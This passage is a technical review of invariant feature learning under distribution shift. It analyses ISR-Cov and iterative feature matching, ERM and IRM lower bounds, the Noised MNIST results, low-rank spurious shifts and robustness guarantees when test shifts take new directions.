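ISR-Cov also matched the oracle with two environments on Example 2, the cows and camels problem, but its theorem does not explain why, because the conditional covariance changes across environments in only one of the five background directions. For cows, the background is grass with probability p and sand otherwise, which adds a variance of 20p(1 − p) along the line from sand to grass. This added variance is 0.95, 0.58 and 0.20 in the first three environments. The variance in the other four background directions does not change, so the difference between two covariances has nine zero eigenvalues, although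 there are only five invariant features. Wang and colleagues are therefore not quite right to count Example 2 among the problems that meet their variance condition, and Chen and colleagues are not quite right to describe its conditional covariances as identical across environments.

ISR-Cov probably picks the right five directions because the animal features are so small in scale that the sampling errors in their variances are also tiny. Ranking the eigenvalues by absolute value therefore puts those five directions first. If the animal and background features had similar scales, sampling error would determine which five of the nine directions ISR-Cov kept, which could make it lose some of the animal features.

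## Iterative feature matching with logarithmically many environments

Iterative feature matching (IFM), the main algorithm in Chen and colleagues' paper, needs more environments than the two-environment method in their appendix, but the number grows only logarithmically with d_s. IFM looks for features whose class-conditional covariance is the same in several environments. A popular family of deep-learning methods does something similar.

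### The smoothed covariance assumption

The data model is again the linear Gaussian one with general covariances. Given the label, the spurious features in environment e have an arbitrary mean and the covariance

S_e = S̄_e + G_e G_eᵀ.

S̄_e can be any covariance matrix, even one chosen by an adversary, as long as the square of its largest eigenvalue is at most a constant D. Each environment has its own d_s × d_s matrix G_e, whose entries are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution.

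The idea comes from smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng developed to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is usually fast even though some inputs make it very slow. Smoothed analysis adds random noise to a worst-case input and measures the algorithm's performance on the result. In IFM, the noise prevents an adversary from tuning the environments' covariances so precisely that a spurious feature looks invariant.

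The random part adds a variance of about d_s along any fixed direction, or about 1,000 if there are 1,000 spurious dimensions. This added variance typically differs between two environments by about 2√d_s, or 63, which is large in absolute terms but only 6% of the total. With n examples of a class per environment, sampling error alone produces a relative difference of about 2/√n, so a learner needs n well above d_s to detect a change along a given direction.

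With unlimited data, a weaker random part would require few extra environments. Dividing G_e G_eᵀ by 100 has the same effect as multiplying S̄_e by 100, because the mixing map can absorb a change of scale. This multiplies D by 10,000, but the required number of environments depends on D only through its logarithm.

### The algorithm, round by round

IFM starts with all d input dimensions and repeats three steps.

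1. Draw a batch of training environments that no earlier round has used.
2. Find the largest r for which some projection of the current features onto r perpendicular directions has the same class-conditional second moments in every environment of the batch.
3. Replace the current features with that projection.

It stops when d_c dimensions remain and fits a classifier to them by ERM on all the training environments. If x now stands for the current features and the rows of U are the r directions, the condition in step 2 is

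E[U x xᵀ Uᵀ | y] = C for every environment in the batch,

with U Uᵀ = I and the same matrix C throughout. Without the requirement U Uᵀ = I, the algorithm could satisfy the condition trivially by setting U to zero.

Second moments equal the covariance plus the outer product of the mean with itself, so they depend on the class means. But Chen and colleagues' proof and the loss they propose for practical use both compare covariances, so the rest of this section treats IFM as matching covariances.

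Step 2 looks for the largest matching projection to avoid losing invariant features. These features match in every batch, so if a matching projection lacked one, adding it would give a larger projection that still matches. The largest projection therefore contains all the invariant features, and any other dimensions come from spurious features that happen to match.

IFM can keep a spurious feature in one round and discard it in the next. In the earlier example, two uncorrelated spurious features change variance between environments, z₂ from 1 to 4 and z₃ from 4 to 1. Suppose there is also an invariant feature z₁. The sum z₂ + z₃ and the difference z₂ − z₃ each match across the two environments, but their covariance does not, so IFM cannot keep both. It keeps z₁ and one of the two, say the sum.

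The second round uses two new environments. In one of them, z₂ and z₃ have variances 2 and 3 and covariance 1, which gives the sum a variance of 7. In the other, they have variances 3 and 1 and covariance 0, which gives it a variance of 4. The sum no longer matches, and only z₁ remains. (The difference would have failed as well, with variances of 3 and 4.)

ISR-Cov, the two-environment method of Wang and colleagues, would have found z₁ from the first two environments alone. It keeps a direction v only if Δv = 0, where Δ is the difference between the two covariance matrices. This means that the covariance of vᵀx with every other feature stays the same. IFM needs more environments because it applies a weaker test, U Δ Uᵀ = 0, which checks only the covariances among the features it keeps. Once IFM drops the difference feature, it ignores that feature's changed covariance with the sum, which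 would have shown that the sum is spurious.

### Why each round removes at least half of the spurious dimensions

Chen and colleagues prove that, under the smoothed covariance assumption and with unlimited data, IFM outputs the invariant predictor after O(log d_s) rounds. The probability of failure is exponentially small in d_s. Each batch needs only a constant number of environments, up to logarithmic factors.

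A parameter count motivates the algorithm. Suppose we matched all the environments at once and looked directly for a projection onto d_c dimensions. The projection has d_c × d free entries, and each environment gives d_c × d_c equations, so a unique answer needs more than about d/d_c environments. With three invariant and 1,024 spurious dimensions, that is about 343 environments.

Even this rough count is optimistic, because a projection can keep all the invariant features and add a single spurious direction. That direction has d_s − 1 degrees of freedom and only one variance to match per environment, so by the same kind of counting, matching may not rule it out until there are about d_s environments.

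Projections that use many spurious directions are much easier to rule out. A set of k spurious directions has k(d_s − k) degrees of freedom, and each additional environment imposes k(k + 1)/2 equations, one for each variance and covariance among the k features. When d_s = 1,024 and k = 512, there are 262,144 degrees of freedom and 131,328 equations per additional environment, so two additional environments give more equations than degrees of freedom. IFM is therefore designed to remove only half of the remaining spurious directions at a time.

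The proof has to establish this rigorously for every projection, including those that an adversary's choice of S̄_e favours. For a fixed projection onto k spurious directions, the random parts of the covariances almost certainly produce a large mismatch between environments. The fixed parts cannot reliably cancel it, because they do not depend on the random draws. The probability of a small mismatch falls roughly as exp(−c E k²), where c is a constant and E here is the number of environments in the batch.

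There are infinitely many projections, so Chen and colleagues use a finite grid with a point close to every projection. The grid needs about exp(k(d_s − k)) points, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The failure probabilities over the grid add up to a small total once E k² exceeds k(d_s − k) times that logarithm, so E has to be of order d_s/k times a logarithm. For k = d_s/2, the ratio d_s/k is 2, so E only has to be of logarithmic order.

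This argument uses only the covariances between different projected features, so it requires at least two such features. A separate argument shows that three environments are enough, with probability one, to handle the last one or two spurious dimensions.

The later rounds rely on fresh batches of environments. The spurious features that survive the first round match across the first batch by construction, so testing them on that batch again would remove nothing. The next batch's random covariances are independent of the first round's choice, so the proof can treat the surviving features as a fixed set and repeat the argument with half as many dimensions. Chen and colleagues describe using fresh batches as preventing the environments from "colluding" to create a solution that depends on spurious features.

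Stationary subspace analysis addresses a related problem in time series that mix stable and changing signals. As *Geometry-aware stationary subspace analysis* (2016) describes it, the method divides the series into epochs and finds the projection whose mean and covariance vary least across them. The epochs serve as environments, but the data have no labels. *Fano schemes of generic intersections and machine learning* (2013) uses algebraic geometry to determine how many epochs are needed to identify the projection uniquely. It matches all the epochs at once, as in the parameter count above, rather than in rounds as IFM does.

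### How many environments the theorem requires

With 1,024 spurious dimensions, nine rounds of halving leave two, and a tenth round removes those. The theorem does not give a specific number of environments, because the batch size contains unstated constants.

It also contains logarithms that the headline result of O(log d_s) environments leaves out. The main lemma requires each batch to have a size of order

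log(D/d_s) + log d_s.

Multiplying a batch of order log d_s by about log d_s rounds gives a total of order (log d_s)². Chen and colleagues do not carry out this sum. Their appendix contains a more detailed condition for a round that reduces the spurious dimensions from k to k′:

batch size > b₁ · (k − k′)/(k′ − 1) · max{1, log(D/((k′ − 1)d_s)), log(d_s/(k′ − 1))},

where b₁ is an unspecified constant. If D is at most d_s², the last logarithm is at least as large as the one containing D. For d_s = 1,024, adding up the nine halvings then gives about 43 b₁ environments, plus three for the final round. The halving from 1,024 to 512 contributes only 1.0 to the 43, while the one from 4 to 2 contributes 13.9. IRM needs 1,025 environments for the same problem, so at this size the bound improves on IRM only if b₁ is below about 24.

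For exact matching, an elementary argument gives an actual number. *Stationary subspace analysis of nonstationary covariance processes* (2019) uses a formula for the largest subspace on which a symmetric matrix produces no variation, in the sense that U Δ Uᵀ = 0. If the matrix has d₀ zero, d₊ positive and d₋ negative eigenvalues, that subspace has dimension

d₀ + min(d₊, d₋).

For two environments under the smoothed covariance assumption, Δ has d_c zero eigenvalues, and its other d_s eigenvalues are positive or negative. The largest matching projection therefore contains the invariant features and at most d_s/2 spurious dimensions. Each new pair of environments removes at least half of the remaining spurious dimensions in the same way, and when only one is left, the next pair removes it.

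Two environments per round are therefore enough, so IFM needs at most 2(⌊log₂ d_s⌋ + 1) environments, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 1,024 spurious dimensions, it needs at most 22 environments over eleven rounds. Chen and colleagues do not make this argument, and it does not fully replace their proof because it rules out only exact matches. Their proof also shows that every projection with too many spurious directions has a mismatch well above zero. A real optimizer needs this margin because it never reaches exactly zero.

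### ERM and IRM under the same assumption

Random covariances might have made the problem easier for every method, so Chen and colleagues also prove negative results for ERM and IRM, assuming in both cases that E is at most d_s. They pair each training environment with a test environment that is identical except that the spurious mean has the opposite sign.

For ERM, take a linear classifier with a unit-norm weight vector. In training environment e, let a be the contribution of the invariant features to its average score on positive examples, b_e the contribution of the spurious features, and s_e the standard deviation of the score. The classifier's accuracy is F((a + b_e)/s_e) in environment e and F((a − b_e)/s_e) in the paired test environment, where F is the standard normal distribution function. If a + b_e is at least 2a, then b_e is at least a, and the test accuracy is at most 50%.

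The theorem turns this into a condition on training accuracy. Let the invariant features have covariance σ_c² I and let the fixed part of the spurious covariance be σ² I. Any classifier with an accuracy of at least

F(2‖μ_c‖ / min(σ_c, σ))

in every training environment does no better than chance in every test environment.

Whether ERM reaches this threshold depends on the data. If ‖μ_c‖/σ_c = 1 and σ is at least σ_c, the invariant predictor is 84% accurate and the threshold is 97.7%, so the theorem does not cover a classifier with 95% training accuracy. Chen and colleagues argue that the condition is mild when invariant features make up a small share of the input. If 3 of 1,000 dimensions are invariant, ‖μ_c‖² = 0.003 and both standard deviations are 1, the threshold is only 54%. But the invariant predictor is then only 52% accurate, so the condition is easy to meet largely because the invariant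 features carry almost no information about the label.

The proof never uses the assumption that E is at most d_s, so the theorem does not show that ERM starts to work at d_s + 1 environments. The number of environments matters only indirectly. With few environments, one set of spurious weights can produce a large positive b_e in all of them, but with many unrelated spurious means, there may be no classifier that reaches the threshold in all of them.

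For IRM, the theorem constructs a purely spurious feature that satisfies the constraint. If E is at most d_s and the spurious means are linearly independent, there is a nonzero vector u with

uᵀ S_e u = uᵀ μ_e for every training environment e.

The mean of the feature uᵀz_e then equals its variance in each environment, so the best weight on it is the same in every environment, as in the original model.

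The proof is geometric. For each environment, the vectors u that satisfy the equation form an ellipsoid through the origin. When d such ellipsoids in d-dimensional space intersect transversally, they meet in an even number of points. The origin is one, so there must be another. In two dimensions, for example, two circles that cross at one point also cross at a second.

Let two environments have spurious means (2, 0) and (0, 4) and spurious covariances I and 2I. The vector u = (1, 1) solves both equations. The feature z₂ + z₃ has mean 2 and variance 2 in the first environment, and mean 4 and variance 4 in the second. IRM can keep this feature because its best weight is the same in both environments, but feature matching rejects it because its variance doubles. With a third environment of mean (−1, 0) and covariance I, the feature would violate IRM's constraint too, since it would have mean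 −1 and variance 2 there.

This theorem shows that IRM's constraint permits a spurious solution, but not that IRM selects it. IRM selects the permitted solution with the lowest training loss, which is the spurious one only if the spurious features are informative enough. The earlier lower bound by Rosenfeld and colleagues is stronger in this respect because it also shows that the spurious solution has the lower training loss.

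The paper's wording changed accordingly. In the abstract of the 2021 preprint, Chen and colleagues write that ERM and IRM "cannot generalize" when the number of environments grows more slowly than d_s. In the NeurIPS version, they write that the two methods "can fail to find the optimal invariant predictor", which is closer to what the theorems prove.

### Gaussian data and Noised MNIST

Chen and colleagues first tested IFM on Gaussian data with three invariant and 32 spurious dimensions. Each invariant feature had mean 1 and variance 1, so the invariant predictor was 95.8% accurate. They drew the spurious means from a normal distribution with variance 10 in each coordinate and set S̄_e to zero, leaving only the random part G_e G_eᵀ. They used 3 to 15 training environments, fewer than the 33 that IRM requires, with 1,000 samples in each.

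The comparison included CORAL (correlation alignment), the practical method that most resembles IFM. CORAL trains a neural network to classify while penalizing differences between environments in the means and covariances of its features. Unlike IFM, it does not require perpendicular directions, trains the features and the classifier together, and normally matches features only at the last layer, using all the environments.

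IFM had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments, and both IFM and CORAL needed far fewer environments than ERM or IRM. A three-layer version of IFM that used separate environments for each layer did almost as well as one that used all of them in every layer. The experiment supports the ranking the theory predicts, on data that closely follow the theory's assumptions, but it does not test the ERM theorem because the threshold becomes 100% when S̄_e = 0. The matching loss also included class means, so the benefit may not have come from covariances alone.

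The second experiment, Noised MNIST, used images of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues divided 60,000 images into 12 groups and added a row of 28 noise pixels to each image. In training, the average noise pattern depended on the digit, so a network could predict the digit from the noise. Each digit's average pattern was the same in all the training environments, but the covariance of the noise changed. At test time, the noise followed the pattern of a randomly chosen digit, so it carried no information about the true digit.

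They trained networks with one to six layers. Test accuracies for three of the architectures are below, with the number of units in each layer in brackets.

| Method | One layer (24) | Three narrowing layers (128, 50, 24) | Three equal layers (24, 24, 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.6% | 56.0% | 62.1% |
| IRM | 59.0% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| CORAL, last layer only | 69.1% | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| CORAL, every layer, separate environments | 69.1% | 75.5% | 70.6% |
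| CORAL, every layer, all environments | 69.1% | 77.9% | 70.4% |

The standard deviations over five runs were at most one percentage point. Matching every layer improved on last-layer CORAL by 10 to 13 points with narrowing layers, but by only about 3 with layers of equal width. This fits the idea that features should lose dimensions as they are matched. However, part of the gain made up for a loss, because last-layer CORAL did worse with three narrowing layers than with one.

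The proof depends on using a fresh batch of environments in each layer, but the results show that this was not the source of the improvement. Using all the environments in every layer was 2.4 points better with narrowing layers and made no real difference with equal layers. Chen and colleagues present the separate batches mainly as a way to save computation.

IFM chooses its features without looking at the labels. Chen and colleagues note in the preprint that, with the networks used on Noised MNIST, such a procedure would fail to extract features informative about the digit. They therefore tested a modified CORAL there instead of IFM, matching more layers and keeping the classification loss.

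The data also favour methods that compare covariances, because the changing covariance is the only sign that the noise is spurious, so ISR-Mean would find nothing to remove. But the best accuracy, 77.9%, is far below the 97% or more that small networks usually reach on ordinary MNIST. Either the network still relied on the noise or matching removed useful information about the digits.

All these accuracies are probably somewhat optimistic, because Chen and colleagues chose the learning rate and penalty strengths that gave the highest accuracy on the test environments, which a real learner does not have. This tends to favour methods with more settings. They considered four values for each setting, which gives four combinations for ERM, 16 for IRM and CORAL, and 64 for a method with both a matching penalty and a penalty for directions that are not perpendicular. This probably does not explain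 the gap of almost 22 points between ERM and the best version of CORAL, but it could partly explain smaller differences between the matching methods.

### Does the theorem explain why feature matching works?

Two environments already suffice under the same assumption, so the case for IFM rests on Chen and colleagues' stated aim of explaining why distribution matching works in practice. At the time, matching methods such as CORAL were among the best performers on PACS, VLCS and DomainNet, but they had no useful guarantees. Existing error bounds depended on how much the environments' input distributions differed, and on these benchmarks that difference is at its maximum, which makes the bounds vacuous.

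The theorem provides a model in which matching succeeds with few environments and IRM may not. It shows that requiring features to have the same distribution across environments can rule out spurious solutions that meet IRM's weaker requirement that a single classifier be optimal in all of them. That part of the explanation plausibly carries over to CORAL, since it concerns what the two objectives measure.

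The environment count does not carry over so easily, because CORAL normally matches all the environments at once in a single layer, where a spurious direction can adapt to every environment. The theorem avoids this problem only by splitting the environments into batches and fixing the projection after each batch. On benchmarks with four to six environments, IFM with batches of two could run at most three rounds, and three rounds are guaranteed to remove all the spurious dimensions only if there are at most seven of them.

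The theorem also assumes that IFM solves the search in step 2 exactly. The search is non-convex, and the practical version uses stochastic gradient descent, which may stop at a poor solution. If a matching projection exists but gradient descent misses it, IFM treats r as too large and may discard invariant features, which later rounds cannot recover.

A batch of two has an exact solution. If p is an eigenvector of Δ with a positive eigenvalue λ and q is one with a negative eigenvalue −κ, the direction √κ p + √λ q satisfies the matching condition because its positive and negative contributions cancel. Combining eigenvectors in such pairs and adding those with eigenvalue zero gives the largest matching projection. But the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are the invariant directions that ISR-Cov keeps, so computing this solution already solves the whole problem and makes further rounds unnecessary.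 This shortcut is not available for larger batches, which require one projection that works for several matrices at once.

Later work on linear regression has similarly found that few environments can be enough even when the search is computationally hard. Here, the invariant part is a subset of the observed variables rather than a hidden subspace. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) shows that two environments are enough to estimate the invariant coefficients consistently, under a different invariance condition from IFM's. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) then identifies a computational barrier to finding the invariant variables and shows that an additional assumption removes it. Under that assumption, a learner can examine each variable separately and penalize those whose individual regression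 coefficients vary between environments.

*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) instead treats invariant prediction as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with both continuous and discrete variables. These results show that having few environments does not make a search easy, though none of them proves that IFM's own search is hard.

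IFM also requires d_c as an input, because it stops when that many dimensions remain. With exact data, a user could instead run rounds until a fresh batch removes nothing, since every batch removes at least one spurious dimension if any are left. With finite data, even invariant features never match perfectly, so the user has to choose a tolerance for mismatch, which will discard invariant features if it is too strict and keep spurious ones if it is too loose. As with ISR-Mean, accuracy on held-out data from the training environments is a poor guide to this choice.

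## What happens when spurious features shift in a structured way

The guarantees for ISR-Mean, ISR-Cov and IFM require spurious features to change in every direction across the training environments. Real environments often differ for only a few reasons. Photographs vary with lighting, handwriting with the style taught in schools, and brain scans with the scanner. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* lists manufacturer, model, magnetic field strength, head coil, voxel size and acquisition parameters as properties that repeatedly affect brain measurements. If spurious features change only through a few such causes, some spurious directions may never vary across the training environments.

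A few causes can still affect every measured feature. *Mapping the structure and microstructure of the adolescent brain*, a review of a large American study of children, describes an analysis that found scanner-induced variance in every structural and diffusion feature it examined, with the manufacturer and the individual scanner often the main sources. But a scanner that brightens the whole image changes all the features in a single direction. The guarantees depend on the number of independent directions of change, which can be far smaller than the number of features that change.

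### The low-rank counterexample

Suppose the spurious block has the form

z_e = w + C u,

where u is a vector of m causes and C is a fixed d_s × m matrix with independent columns. The distribution of u given the label changes between environments. The rest of the block, w, has the same distribution given the label in every training environment and is independent of u given the label. For any vector p with Cᵀp = 0,

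pᵀz_e = pᵀw,

so this combination has the same distribution given the label in every training environment. There are d_s − m independent vectors p of this kind. That many spurious directions therefore look invariant, however large E is. No algorithm can recognize them from the training data, because truly invariant features could have produced exactly the same data.

With five invariant dimensions, 100 spurious ones and three causes, the class means differ across environments only along the three columns of BC, where B is the spurious part of the mixing map. Four environments can reveal all three directions, and adding more then reveals no new ones. PCA therefore returns 102 zero eigenvalues, and ISR-Mean selects its five directions from a 102-dimensional space in which 97 dimensions are spurious.

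Subtracting covariances gives the same result. If T_e is the covariance of u in environment e, then

Σ_1 − Σ_2 = B C (T_1 − T_2) Cᵀ Bᵀ,

which has rank three at most. Averaging over many pairs of environments does not help ISR-Cov, because the same 102 directions have eigenvalue zero for every pair.

IFM gets down to 102 dimensions after at most four environments, by the halving argument for batches of two. After that, all 102 can be matched in every new batch. IFM stops only when it reaches five dimensions, so it uses up the remaining environments without removing any more. IRM's constraint also permits the 97 false invariants, since the best weight on each is the same in every training environment.

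The independence of w and u matters because, if their correlation differed between environments, a single pair of covariances could reveal up to 2m directions, and different pairs could reveal different directions. Methods that compare only class means would still find m directions.

Testing on a held-out training environment does not reveal the problem, because a spurious feature that does not shift across the training environments improves accuracy there too. Accuracy drops only in a new environment where that feature shifts.

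But if future environments also vary only through the same three causes, the 97 directions are safe to use. Keeping them raises accuracy, and ISR-Mean needs only m + 1 = 4 environments instead of 101, provided the user sets it to remove only three directions. Structure is therefore harmful only when a new environment shifts the features along a direction that stayed fixed in training.

### Features that first move at test time

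Suppose every training hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients. The look of a portable image then predicts disease equally well at all of these hospitals. The link breaks at a new hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, although there was no sign in the training data that it could change.

*A linked independent component analysis framework for characterizing site-effect patterns* gives a real example of late discovery in brain imaging, from an analysis that added imaging sites one at a time. Some patterns of difference between sites appeared early and stayed stable, but others became detectable only after a particular combination of scanner and protocol entered the data. Training data from before that point would have contained no evidence that those later patterns varied.

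In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) measured how a missing direction affects accuracy. Their method takes pairs of images that show the same content but differ in a spurious attribute, and computes the difference between the two images' features. It then finds the directions in which these differences are largest across pairs and projects them out before training a classifier. They tested it with features from the pretrained network CLIP on UrbanCars, a data set in which both the background and a second object in the scene predict the car's label. The accuracies below are for ERM alone and for ERM after the projection, always with 256 pairs.

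| Pairs | Background link changed | Object link changed | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| 256 varying the background | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| 128 of each kind | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |
| 256 varying the object | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |

Using pairs that varied only the background lowered the classifier's accuracy by almost 8 points when the object's link to the label changed. The classifier probably relied more on the object once it could no longer use the background. Removing some spurious directions can therefore make the remaining ones more harmful.

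Bai and colleagues also prove a worst-case version. If the projection removes r directions and r* are unstable, at least r* − r unstable directions remain. Any fixed linear classifier that puts weight on one of them has an error rate arbitrarily close to 100% in some environment.

### Environments that nearly repeat one another

General position allows two environments to be nearly identical. In the three-environment example for ISR-Mean, the third environment exposed the combination 2z₂ + 3z₃ by changing its mean from 6 to −5. If the third environment had instead been almost the same as the second, with class mean (1, 0.02, 2.02) compared with the second's (1, 0, 2), the mean of the combination would have risen only from 6 to 6.1.

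The theorem still applies, because the three means are affinely independent. But the smaller of the two spurious eigenvalues is now about 0.00013. With 5,000 positive examples per environment, sampling noise gives the invariant feature z₁ an eigenvalue of about the same size. The learner therefore can't reliably distinguish that spurious direction from z₁, and in practice three environments are no more useful than two.

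Some benchmark domains may differ little in a pretrained network's features. *RADAR* (2026) measures the distance between domains' average feature vectors in DomainNet and OfficeHome, a benchmark of everyday objects in several visual styles. It uses ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, as a reference. Most distances between domains in the two benchmarks were about the same as those for the mildest corruptions. The exceptions were the distances from DomainNet's Quickdraw sketches to its paintings and real photographs, which were similar to those for severe corruptions. The measure compares only means, so domains with similar means could still have different covariances.

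Near-copies also violate the independence between batches that Chen and colleagues assume in their proof about IFM. If ten hospitals bought the same scanner, a feature that matches across the first five will probably match across the other five.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, found such dependence in gene-expression data from 450 donors. They treated each of 44 tissues as a separate data set and computed covariances for 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of genes. Between some tissues there was a clear linear relationship, with the covariances in one tissue explaining 71% of the variation in those of another, while between other tissues the figure was only 2%. Shared donors and physical proximity probably account for some of the similarity. The 44 tissues therefore provide fewer than 44 independent environments.

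### Random perturbation as a defence

One reply to the counterexample is that exact structure never occurs. Two hospitals differ in many small ways, and *Mitigating site effects in covariance* points out that even scanners of the same make and model give different values for some brain measurements. Smoothed analysis and the assumption that Chen and colleagues modelled on it use the same reasoning, that slight random noise destroys exact coincidences.

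We can add a small random part τG_eG_eᵀ to each spurious covariance in the counterexample, where G_e is a fresh random matrix. If τ is zero, 97 false invariants survive any number of environments. If τ is one billionth, two environments are enough to remove all of them given unlimited data, but no realistic amount of data would distinguish the two cases. Spielman and Teng's bound on the simplex algorithm's running time grows as the noise shrinks. By contrast, the number of environments needed here doesn't reflect how weak the noise is, because weaker noise increases the number of examples needed per environment instead.

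The usual error bound for covariance estimates gives its order of magnitude. With n examples in d dimensions, the largest error over all directions is roughly √(d/n) times the typical variance, once n exceeds d. Bai and colleagues' bound for noisy pairs has the same form. To notice a relative change δ in the variance of an unknown direction, a learner needs √(d/n) to be below δ, so n has to be at least of order

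d/δ².

For 512 features, this gives the following numbers of examples per class in each environment, leaving out constants.

| Change in variance | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 |
| 10% | 51,000 |
| 1% | 5.1 million |
| 0.1% | 512 million |

The factor d arises because the learner must search every direction. If it already knew which feature to check, about 20,000 examples would reduce the standard error of that feature's estimated variance to 1%, although reliable detection would take several times more.

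The requirement depends on the direction that changes least, so a large change in lighting cannot compensate for a tiny one in texture. Bai and colleagues confirmed this on digit images with two colour cues, where they knew the unstable subspace exactly. Recovery of that subspace improved when they strengthened the weaker cue's signal and held the stronger one fixed. The recovery error fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of pairs.

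Medical data sets are often much smaller than these figures require. *SCORPION* (2025) introduced a data set of 480 tissue regions, each digitized by five scanners. A typical pathology network produces 384 features for each image. The estimated error is √(384/480) ≈ 0.89, so the covariance errors are nearly as large as the variances. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the 480 regions as independent, although they come from only 48 slides.

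The differences between scanners are much easier to see when images of the same region are paired. In the *SCORPION* analysis, the scanners overlapped so heavily in a plot of unmatched regions that they seemed hardly to differ, but they separated clearly in feature space when the analysis compared each region with the same region on a reference scanner. Matching removes the variation between tissues, which is much larger than the variation between scanners. However, few multi-environment data sets contain the same object in every environment.

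Another problem with the defence is that random perturbations can also change the invariant features. Jeong and Rothenhäusler model a new environment by randomly raising or lowering the probability of every small part of the distribution, as many minor errors might do when another team repeats a study. They warn that there may be no invariant representation under such dense shifts. The smoothed covariance assumption avoids this by adding noise only to the spurious block. If every variance instead drifts by about 1%, a spurious direction that changes by 1% can't be distinguished from an invariant one at any sample size.

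### The opposite bet: sparse mechanism shift

Causal learning often starts from the reverse assumption, that change is sparse and that sparsity is useful. Schölkopf and colleagues state it in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. They write a joint distribution as a product of mechanisms,

P(x_1, …, x_k) = P(x_1 | causes of x_1) × … × P(x_k | causes of x_k),

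and propose that small changes in the distribution usually leave most of these factors alone. Replacing a scanner changes how tissue becomes an image, for instance, but not how a disease changes tissue. In a linear system, altering the average level of one variable moves everything downstream of it along a single line. Sparse mechanism shift thus tends to produce the low-rank differences that defeat the methods above.

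When few mechanisms change between environments, the changes can reveal the direction of cause and effect. Suppose X causes Y through Y = X + noise, where the noise has variance 1, and the variance of X rises from 1 to 4 between two environments. Predicting Y from X gives a slope of 1 and a residual variance of 1 in both environments, so only the distribution of X has changed. In the reverse direction, the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5 and the slope for predicting X from Y rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the same shift requires two changes instead of one. This comparison could not identify the causal direction if both mechanisms changed in every environment.

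In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022), Perry and colleagues turn the idea into a score that counts changed mechanisms. They prove that the score identifies the whole causal graph with high probability if the hypothesis holds. Their variables are observed, whereas spurious features are usually latent and observed only through a mixing map. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) gives conditions under which sparse changes also separate latent variables, even when the learner does not know which variable each intervention changed. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) finds the same reasoning in many causal methods and argues that, after a shift, only the parts of a causal model that changed need updating.

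None of this reveals which mechanisms stayed fixed throughout training but will change later. A learner can at best estimate how likely such a change is. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) gives each latent mechanism its own probability of shifting in a new environment, with a prior that favours small values. Suppose the prior is Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%. After ten environments in which a mechanism has not shifted, the estimated probability that it shifts in the eleventh is 5%. Further environments without a shift would lower the estimate but never to zero, so the learner never treats stability as proof of invariance.

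### Guarantees when test shifts take new directions

Some methods for linear regression guarantee robustness only to shifts in directions that varied in training. Anchor regression uses a variable called the anchor, which marks the source of each example, to protect against shifts of bounded size. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) explains that this guarantee covers only shifts in the span of the anchor's effects. Within that span, the protection is proportional to the variation seen in each direction. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) therefore adds a targeted version, in which the user can specify an expected shift or request extra protection in chosen directions. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) derives an exact worst-case risk from only two environments, but only for a class of shifts built from the differences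 between them.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask what any algorithm can guarantee outside these directions. In their model, environment e adds a random shift A_e to the inputs:

X = A_e + η,

Y = β*ᵀX + ξ.

The noise terms η and ξ have the same joint distribution in every environment but may be correlated, so ordinary least squares does not recover β*. The training data determine β* only along directions in which the mean or variance of A_e changed. The learner knows only that the component of β* along the remaining directions has length at most some constant c.

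Now let the test environment shift in new directions, with an expected squared length of up to γ′ along any one of them. For a predictor with weights β, let b be the length of its weights on those directions. Its worst-case squared error, over all shifts of this size and all values of β* that fit the training data, is

γ′(c + b)² + terms that do not depend on γ′.

The new shift changes Y by an amount the learner cannot know, and in the worst case the learner's own weights point the wrong way and add to the error. When γ′ is large enough, the best predictor ignores the new directions by setting b to zero. Its error still grows as γ′c², so a shift twice as long adds four times as much error. When γ′ is small, the best predictor keeps some weight on the new directions, because those inputs still help in ordinary cases. If the test shifts stay in familiar directions, the best achievable error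 levels off however large the shifts become.

Kostin and colleagues tested this on single-cell gene-expression data. They predicted each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined unperturbed cells with cells in which an experiment had switched off one of the three predictors. At test time, they mixed in cells with a different predictor switched off.

When the test data contained no new kind of perturbation, anchor regression and a related method called DRIG were the most accurate. When the test data included cells with a new kind of perturbation, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the predictor designed for partial knowledge did better than all three. Its advantage grew with the share of these cells. Each problem had only three inputs and one perturbation in training, so the experiment does not show how the methods compare in high dimensions.

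In the classification model of the earlier sections, a learner cannot ignore unfamiliar directions. In Kostin and colleagues' model, a shift during training reveals how an input affects the target, which makes that input safer to use, whereas in the classification model it reveals that a feature is spurious and should be discarded. The directions that never moved contain all the invariant features as well as the false invariants, so a learner that ignored them all would have nothing reliable left. But if it uses a feature from these directions without being able to rule out that the feature is spurious, its worst-case accuracy is no better than chance. The learner therefore needs outside knowledge about which features can change.

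Overlap between training and test data would also offer protection. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a guarantee that holds if no event common at test time was too rare in training. The paper notes that this condition excludes most cases of practical interest, in which test inputs may never have occurred in training at all. The simplest such case is a feature that has one fixed value in every training environment but changes at test time.

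### How many directions real differences span

The rank of the differences between real environments would show which picture is more accurate. A non-exhaustive search found no studies that measured the full spectrum of these differences across several natural environments. Most related measurements either have an upper limit or measure something slightly different.

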